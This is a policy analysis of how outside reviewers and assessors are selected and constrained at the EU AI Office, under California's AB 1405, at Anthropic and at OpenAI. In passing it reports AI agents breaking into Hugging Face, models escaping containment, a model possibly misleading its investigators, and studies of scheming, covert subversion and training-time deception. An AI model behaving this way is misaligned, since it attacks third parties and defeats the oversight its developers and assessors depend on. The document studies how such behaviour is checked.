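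Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the ASPIRE checklist, both sit on the panel. Both have published firm views on how outsiders should scrutinise AI companies, and the Commission evidently did not treat this as disqualifying. Companies and civil society have seats on a separate Advisory Forum, so the panel avoids the pressure on a body like Google's council to represent different groups as well as supply expertise.

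#### How the panel divides its work

For each task, the Commission consults the panel's chair and can appoint two contributors and a rapporteur, who leads the work. It considers members' expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security concerns, and asks them beforehand whether they want the job. The panel is therefore a standing pool that supplies a small team for each case, and a member with a conflict can stay off the team without leaving the panel. If the Commission also hires a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether this would bias the member's other work and, if so, reassign that work.

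Members can also start work on their own initiative, most importantly by preparing a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an unofficial guide, the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or when a model appears to meet the Act's conditions for systemic risk. One such condition is high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or request changes.

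The table gives the support that each kind of request needs and the body that decides on it.

| Request | Support needed | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action on a qualified alert | A majority of the panel (31 of 60) | AI Office | Two weeks |
| Information from an AI company | The rapporteur and a third of the panel (20 of 60) | AI Office | Two weeks |
| A hearing with outside parties | Three members | The chair, who may ask the secretariat to arrange it | None in the regulation |
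| Expert help for a national authority | No vote by the panel | AI Office | Two weeks |

The two weeks start only when the AI Office has a complete request, and the Office can ask for more material before it decides. The panel also needs time to draft an alert and win 31 votes. The high threshold protects companies from a damaging accusation by a handful of members, but it works badly in emergencies and makes it hard for a specialist to act alone. If only two members understood a new virological risk, they would have to persuade 29 others. They might also have to do this work unpaid, because the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office requests.

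Confidentiality makes it harder to persuade the rest of the panel. When the AI Office obtains documents from a company at the panel's request, only the rapporteur and contributors may see them, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe how the team will protect them. If those documents supported an alert, the other members might have to vote partly on trust. The rules protect trade secrets well but reduce the benefit of having 60 experts.

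National authorities that supervise AI products on the market can borrow the panel's experts. An authority applies to the AI Office and explains why it needs help. The Office considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, how much capacity the panel has and whether other countries will still get their share. If the Office approves, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. This lets a small country consult a specialist it could not afford to employ.

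#### The panel in late 2026

The panel took almost 15 months to set up. The European Commission adopted the regulation in March 2025, accepted applications from June to September, and announced the members on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Recruiting for 60 places under public rules took most of that time, and a funder looking for three reviewers would need far less. Still, a process like this would have to start before a dangerous application arrived.

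Once its members were in place, the panel could react faster. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. The members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and whether people can still monitor models adequately. Within about six weeks they had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the companies about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a press report that the Commission also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

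The panel first met in person on November 23, when members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The European Commission's account of the meeting does not mention any qualified alert. It is too early to tell whether the panel would use its power to issue one against a major company, or how the AI Office would respond.

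The panel also does not approve experiments in advance. Its tasks concern AI models and systems and the enforcement of the AI Act, so the university group could not send it the virology plan. Even with OpenAI and Anthropic, it asked its questions after models had escaped containment.

### Registers that leave the choice to companies

California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, takes a lighter approach. A state agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of the law and its earlier versions.

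Auditors will pay an annual fee, give the agency information about themselves to publish and display their registration number in advertisements. After an audit, they must give the company a report with a signed statement that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some reporting and independence requirements if they meet certain conditions, and their state board investigates complaints against them.

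These rules make auditors easier to identify and discipline. But the official summary mentions no test of expertise, so a company may learn little from a registration number about whether an auditor can judge a biological risk. By contrast, the EU asked its candidates to prove they knew one of the relevant subjects.

Legislators also changed the bill's rules on conflicts of interest. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company while taking part in the audit. It also forbids an audit by anyone with a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule might still exclude a recent employee, but it leaves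 that open to dispute, which a fixed period would have avoided.

The agency expected an earlier version of the register scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

The rules on selling and advertising audits suggest a market in which each company picks an auditor from the register, and the summary does not mention the state assigning one. California will therefore provide part of what a standing pool does by checking auditors and setting rules for them in advance, but it will not engage them for individual cases, and companies can still recruit case by case.

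The register also depends on other laws to create a need for audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analyzes an early version of the bill, describes minimum standards for AI audits carried out under state statutes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813. The journalist Richard Ramos reports that SB 813 establishes a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law. Illinois's SB 315 addresses demand more directly by requiring audits.

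If the law requires companies to hire an auditor from a register but lets them choose which one, they could pick the auditor they expect to be most lenient. Researchers have studied this problem in an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

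## How Anthropic chooses reviewers for its Risk Reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chooses the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The Trust is a group of outside trustees who elect some of the company's directors, and its approval is meant to limit Anthropic's freedom to choose a lenient reviewer. These rules are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. METR has published at least five reviews of the company's risk assessments, most of them before or outside the formal procedure.

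### What the reviewers judge

A Risk Report is Anthropic's own account of how dangerous its models are and why it thinks their benefits justify the risks. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers publicly available models and internal models that could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

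Anthropic assesses four dangers. A model could help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons, or help a well-funded team to design new ones. A model with wide access inside an important organisation could sabotage the organisation's work. Models could also speed up research, particularly on AI itself, so much that the other dangers arrive very quickly. For each danger, Anthropic presents its test results, describes its safeguards and estimates the remaining risk.

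Reviewers therefore judge an argument about existing models, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did. An Anthropic team planning something like the virology experiment would not have to show them its plan, although a later report might cover the resulting model.

The review also comes late in Anthropic's process. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and have the final say on any plans that depend on it. They then share it with the board and the Trust, and external reviewers receive it within a week. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. For now, the review rules do not require Anthropic to wait for a reviewer's opinion or act on it.

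### When a review is mandatory

Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version is "significantly redacted".

Either of two developments would cross the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Or Anthropic could observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

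Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that extra computing power and better algorithms together normally have the same effect as multiplying computing power by nine each year. A developer progressing at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. Making researchers twice as productive might not double the rate, because twice as much work may produce less than twice as much progress.

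A report is significantly redacted if the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer, the board or the Trust can each make that judgement. At least 200 employees also see the full report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the capability condition as a very high bar. The condition is also narrow. Even if Anthropic removed vital evidence about a model's ability to help with biological weapons, these rules would require an outside review only if the model had also crossed the threshold for automated research.

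Anthropic can also change the threshold, and has done so twice since version 3.0. In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of improvement slowed, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue. This is a sensible argument about when to expect runaway progress, but a company in that position could still have very powerful models, and outsiders might have good reason to check its safeguards.

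The Trust can fill some of these gaps by requesting an external review of all or part of a report, even if neither condition is met. But the review can be private, so the public might not see the findings. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report, and urged it to do so next time.

### Who can be a reviewer

Reviewers need significant experience in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. Anthropic particularly wants them to understand how such tests can mislead, for example when a model pretends during training to share its developers' aims. This expertise suits the sections on sabotage and automated research. The sections on biological weapons also need a reviewer who knows biology. Since July, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to divide a report among specialists, as long as at least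 one external reviewer sees every section.

Reviewers must also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic says they should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with it and similar companies. Because of the word "entirely", an organisation that earned most of its income from AI companies and the rest from a foundation could still qualify, even though losing those companies' business would severely damage it.

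The rules on conflicts of interest are firmer. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation's chain of command cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also cannot be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. Including managers is useful because a reviewer with no shares in Anthropic might still soften a finding to please a manager who has some.

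Unlike NIH's guidance, these rules do not mention close friends or recent colleagues. They also leave out past advisory roles and, unlike California's new law for auditors, do not bar reviewers from seeking a job with the company during a review. Holden Karnofsky, once listed as an adviser to ARC Evals, later co-wrote the first Anthropic risk report that METR reviewed. This does not show that METR was lenient, but whoever selects reviewers should know about such connections, and readers might want them disclosed.

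### Access and publication

Under the formal procedure, Anthropic may redact the reviewers' copy of the report only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not just because a passage is sensitive or might leak. Anthropic also expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions, but the policy does not require it to give them access to models, raw data or staff.

Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, state their disagreements, and recommend ways to reduce the risks. They also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether the hidden material matters to any disagreement. This helps ordinary readers, who cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a weak part of the argument.

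Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size, cost or design. They can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Like the members of ARC Evals' oversight committee, they can criticise in public but have no veto.

### From consultation to approval

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, had the company select reviewers "in consultation with" the board and the Trust, so Anthropic could have hired a reviewer over the trustees' objections. Version 3.2, effective April 29, required the Trust's approval and gave the Trust the power to request reviews. Anthropic (2026) announced both changes in a single sentence and gave no reasons. Version 3.4, which appears to be the latest, kept them.

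Approval is an improvement because the Trust can now block a reviewer who seems too close to the company. But Anthropic still selects the candidates. If it proposed only organisations that were reluctant to criticise publicly, the Trust could reject them all, but the policy gives it no power to appoint a tougher one itself. There is also no rule on how much Anthropic pays reviewers or whether it must explain why it stopped using one, so the hope of future work could still influence them.

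The Trust's independence also has limits. It relies on Anthropic for regular briefings about models and risks. The board can also amend the policy after consulting the trustees, without their consent, so it could take away the power over reviewers that the policy gives them. Anthropic would have to publish the change, which might be embarrassing.

These rules protect well against a company quietly hiring a friend, but less well against the subtler problem of a company returning to reviewers whose criticism it finds tolerable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for stronger rules than his company's policy. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he wants government agencies or licensed third parties to carry out mandatory tests, and regulators to be able to block dangerous models. California's register shows that licensing alone would not settle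 who picks the tester.

### METR's reviews so far

The company began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which described its assessment as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR. The table lists METR's reviews of this and later reports.

| Subject | Review published | Time since the report's release | What METR saw |
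|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 28, 2025 | Same day | Redacted and unredacted drafts, internal materials, written answers and staff interviews |
| Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | March 12, 2026 | 30 days | The unredacted report and other non-public evidence |
| Automated research, February 2026 Risk Report | May 8, 2026 | About ten weeks | Non-public materials, including some from an earlier review |
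| Misalignment, August 2026 Risk Report | October 20, 2026 | 67 days | The internal version of the report |
| Automated research, August 2026 Risk Report | November 5, 2026 | 83 days | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data |

Reviewers' access varied more than the policy might suggest. In the pilot, reviewers could read drafts and question staff, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal report and called their work relatively lightweight. They therefore had little way to tell whether Anthropic had left something out.

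METR has been involved so often that it resembles a standing reviewer, although the policy does not establish a pool. It can use what it learned in its previous review, as it did for the February report, whereas a newcomer would have had to ask for that material. The disadvantage is that readers mostly get one organisation's view of what matters.

#### Disagreements and revisions

METR's strongest objection was to the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Readers therefore should not have accepted Anthropic's estimate on the strength of that report, though the risk may still have been low.

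The review process led to new drafts. METR (2026) published its original review of the February section alongside an updated review, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It had done much the same with the Opus 4.6 report, reviewing versions dated February 11 and March 3. Publishing both reviews lets readers see how the company's argument developed, but not whether Anthropic also changed its safeguards.

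According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for a mandatory review, and Anthropic decides when it has been crossed.

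On misalignment, thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up METR's October review as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk was low.

#### Vetoes and redactions

For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of the text. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made small edits after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. These terms gave the reviewers much less freedom to publish than Anthropic's policy does, probably because the review was voluntary and fell outside the formal procedure. Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed, and the Trust had not requested a review. METR had also agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and expected later engagements to be different. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because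 the reviewers know that their harshest findings might never appear.

In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In the wider investigation behind that month's review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers gave their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR supplied a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

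Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a concern about information hazards, and it may well be justified. But Anthropic also has a competitive interest in withholding the details, so an outside opinion on the redactions is useful.

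#### Time

None of the three reviews of Risk Reports appeared within 30 days of the report's release. The policy's 30 days run from when the reviewers receive the report, so METR did not necessarily miss a deadline, and these voluntary reviews may have had a different one. Reviews with deeper access probably take longer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the wider investigation lasted 11 weeks. It also lists two internal models that Anthropic finished training between August and October, so the company already had newer models by the time METR published its opinion on the models of July 15.

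### Anthropic declares the threshold met

In its November assessment, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The 1.9 estimate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but the interval is too wide to settle whether the rate of improvement has doubled.

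Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was already close to making it. In a filing that Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* dates to November 2, the company had warned that it might soon reach the threshold.

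It is unclear whether this makes an external review mandatory for the next Risk Report, which is due by mid-February 2027. The requirement applies to reports that cover a model past the threshold, and Anthropic said on November 9 that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed it. If the report covers only models like Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could argue that it does not need a review, even though the company has declared the threshold met. The Trust could avoid that argument by requesting a review.

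## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would examine its models and safety work from inside the company. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and sabotage, Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. OpenAI negotiated with each organisation separately. It had already brought in outsiders that summer at much shorter notice.

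### Six days on site after the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their work.

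The reviewers reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work there that evening. METR had recently published a proposal for investigations of this kind, and six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones in it. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR also knew OpenAI well, having evaluated its model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI recruited the reviewers for a single case, but this existing relationship let it do so quickly.

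The original plan gave the reviewers two days, but OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and noted that it was incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. Wijk and colleagues say they substantially revised their report after each return visit. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to rely on the much narrower first selection.

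The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits for its models and used about $400,000 worth. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. They therefore depended on OpenAI for their main research tool as well as their evidence. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. It was also one of the models involved in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them.

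OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could investigate. Its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The reviewers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from a general account of the scope and terms. It also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

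The reviewers also admitted feeling pressure because METR needs good working relationships with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls on drafting, editing and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. This is unusually direct evidence that reviewers can have a reason to be lenient even when they are unpaid.

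### The November agreements

In September, OpenAI said it expected several outside organisations to examine different parts of its safety cases, according to their expertise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would get time to fix problems before assessors published them and could request redactions.

Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed voluntary commitments at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that one commitment was to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess the companies' safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for this pledge.

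The table compares the publicly known terms.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? | What do models' internals reveal about problems during training? |
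| Team | Six people | Size unclear | Size unclear; OpenAI approves each member | Interpretability researchers; number unclear |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
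| Contact with staff | People OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI makes available | Works with OpenAI's researchers; limits unclear |
| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction requests | Details unclear | A report, subject to redaction requests, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. METR can choose its own priorities within the run that OpenAI has agreed to open. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

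Goodfire's work comes closest to reviewing an experiment while it is running, because its researchers will help monitor training. But the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire can still find real faults in a training run, but it is awkward for an independent assessor to review a company that might buy it.

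Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement's terms. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. If Transluce wants more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns to the committee directly. The terms don't give Transluce the power to stop a training run or a release.

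The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. OpenAI told the Hugging Face reviewers that the main model in the attack was a research model not intended for release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal-only model, the committee would receive the full findings but the public would not. High-risk experiments often involve such models, so a public report could leave out the most important part of the assessment.

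### Apollo's six people and four months

Apollo will examine four claims. The first two are that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, and that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour. The other two concern whether models have attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detection. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

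OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and their ability to check them. The limit on redactions is clearer than the one the Hugging Face reviewers described, although a company can often find a plausible reason to call damaging evidence confidential.

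Information from conversations with staff falls under a stricter rule. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in a formal statement, or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refused and the records were unavailable, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

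The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date. The public can also hold OpenAI to a formal statement later. But staff often know things nobody wrote down, and the rule lets the company decide whether some of them become public.

OpenAI also has some control over which conversations take place. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, the assessors must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wanted to report a problem without their manager knowing would probably not contact Apollo this way.

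### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees learn a great deal from such messages about what worries their colleagues.

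The assessors' own documents support the criticism. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In October, according to Mother Jones, METR had proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

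thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI had seemed to want this in September, when it listed whether its teams met the conditions of their safety cases among the questions for assessors.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That is consistent with gaps in access, because an assessor may see highly sensitive material on one subject and nothing on the next. The lack of standards explains why the terms are uneven, but not why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier.

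The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Both may have a grievance as former employees, but they had seen the process from the inside.

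The dismissals could also affect what OpenAI staff tell assessors. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether OpenAI was justified. Even if it was, remaining staff may now be more cautious with Apollo or METR, including about information they are allowed to share.

### Anthropic's evaluators from Accenture

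Anthropic chose a different kind of organisation, the large consulting firm Accenture. In mid-September it announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company with employee-like access. This could give them a much broader view than OpenAI's assessors will have, and far more time than METR's single embedded tester had in the earlier three-week pilot.

However, Accenture has a business arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. Accenture could put that business at risk by publishing a damaging report, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. Anthropic's rules for Risk Report reviewers exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company, so Accenture might not qualify.

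### What the frontier-auditing proposal asks for

*Frontier AI Auditing* described better terms in January 2026, months before either company announced its embedded assessors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have whatever access the audit requires, which could include a model's internals, training processes, records of computing power allocation and governance, and interviews with staff. Some members of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material on company premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. AI systems might summarize secrets that even those members should not see.

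The proposal also calls for auditors to choose their own measures and widen the scope if they find something unexpected. The Hugging Face reviewers needed that freedom when their first set of transcripts proved inadequate, but it required OpenAI's agreement. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Boards would receive the full report, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will from Transluce.

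To protect independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. People moving between AI companies and auditors would observe a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but the known terms still differ widely between assessors.

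Brundage and colleagues say that current practice reaches, at best, the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They recommend that the most advanced companies soon move to the next level, where assessors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. Apollo and Transluce will get much of that information, but each will look at only part of the company. Brundage and colleagues also propose that conclusions expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Transluce's six weeks of work could become outdated if OpenAI changed its tests the following month.

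Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the proposal, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. These organisations therefore knew what stronger terms would look like before they negotiated with OpenAI. They still accepted weaker ones, which suggests that their main obstacle was a lack of bargaining power.

### A small field with little bargaining power

Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for independent verification, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems. Even fewer can analyse a huge training run or supply six people for four months.

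METR has ties to AI companies even though its policy is to take no payment from them or their employees, apart from free use of their products. It says that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with companies. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people involved in one of its assessments had close personal relationships with such staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs a person's skills against their possible bias.

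Refusing fees also means someone else must pay METR's salaries. Donors can keep an evaluator independent of the companies, but they have to fund it between assessments as well as during them. A small organisation that relied on payment for each assessment would find it harder to turn down bad terms.

Companies can use their stronger position to limit time as well as access. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release in five business days, although the AEF-1 standard says independent evaluations often need at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because companies can otherwise almost dictate the terms.

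### One pool or four recruitments

OpenAI's four assessors have some features of a standing pool. The company has vetted them, written shared protocols and prepared a secure place for them to work. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans further embedded assessments. Some of the relationships are also well established. By July 2026, Apollo had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

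One of METR's reviews for OpenAI resembles the virology application. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out whether a malicious user could make it dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and results and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and internal safety advisers. OpenAI set a narrow scope for the review, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR's stated purpose was to improve the evidence about the model, and did not include deciding whether the fine-tuning itself was safe to do.

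The November agreements are four separate recruitments with some shared rules, though they could later become a pool. They give each organisation a particular job, whereas a pool would let OpenAI send its next risky experiment to any suitable member on terms already agreed. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

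If the agreements become a standing pool, OpenAI will gain speed and continuity, but an assessor with a permanent place has more to lose by upsetting the company, especially if OpenAI alone decides who stays.

Recruiting assessors separately makes it easier to bring in someone new, but each renewal has to be negotiated. OpenAI could decline to renew a critical assessor's agreement and say that it needed different expertise, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether this was true. Each assessor also has to bargain alone. Because each is answering a different question, readers cannot use one report to check whether another was too lenient.

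Fixed terms would help under either arrangement, as would a public explanation whenever OpenAI ended a relationship early. Letting the Safety and Security Committee decide on renewals would help more, since the committee will already receive Transluce's complete findings and hear disputes about access. Assessors would then have less reason to please the teams whose work they examine, though they would still depend on OpenAI for access.

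## How institutional review boards bring in outside experts

An institutional review board (IRB) can stop a study before it starts, a power that OpenAI did not give Transluce. An IRB is a standing committee, but it can call in a specialist when its members lack the knowledge to judge a study's detailed plan, or protocol. For a few studies of children, the board lacks the authority to approve the research, whatever advice it gets, and only the federal government can let it go ahead.

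### Members, conflicts and consultants

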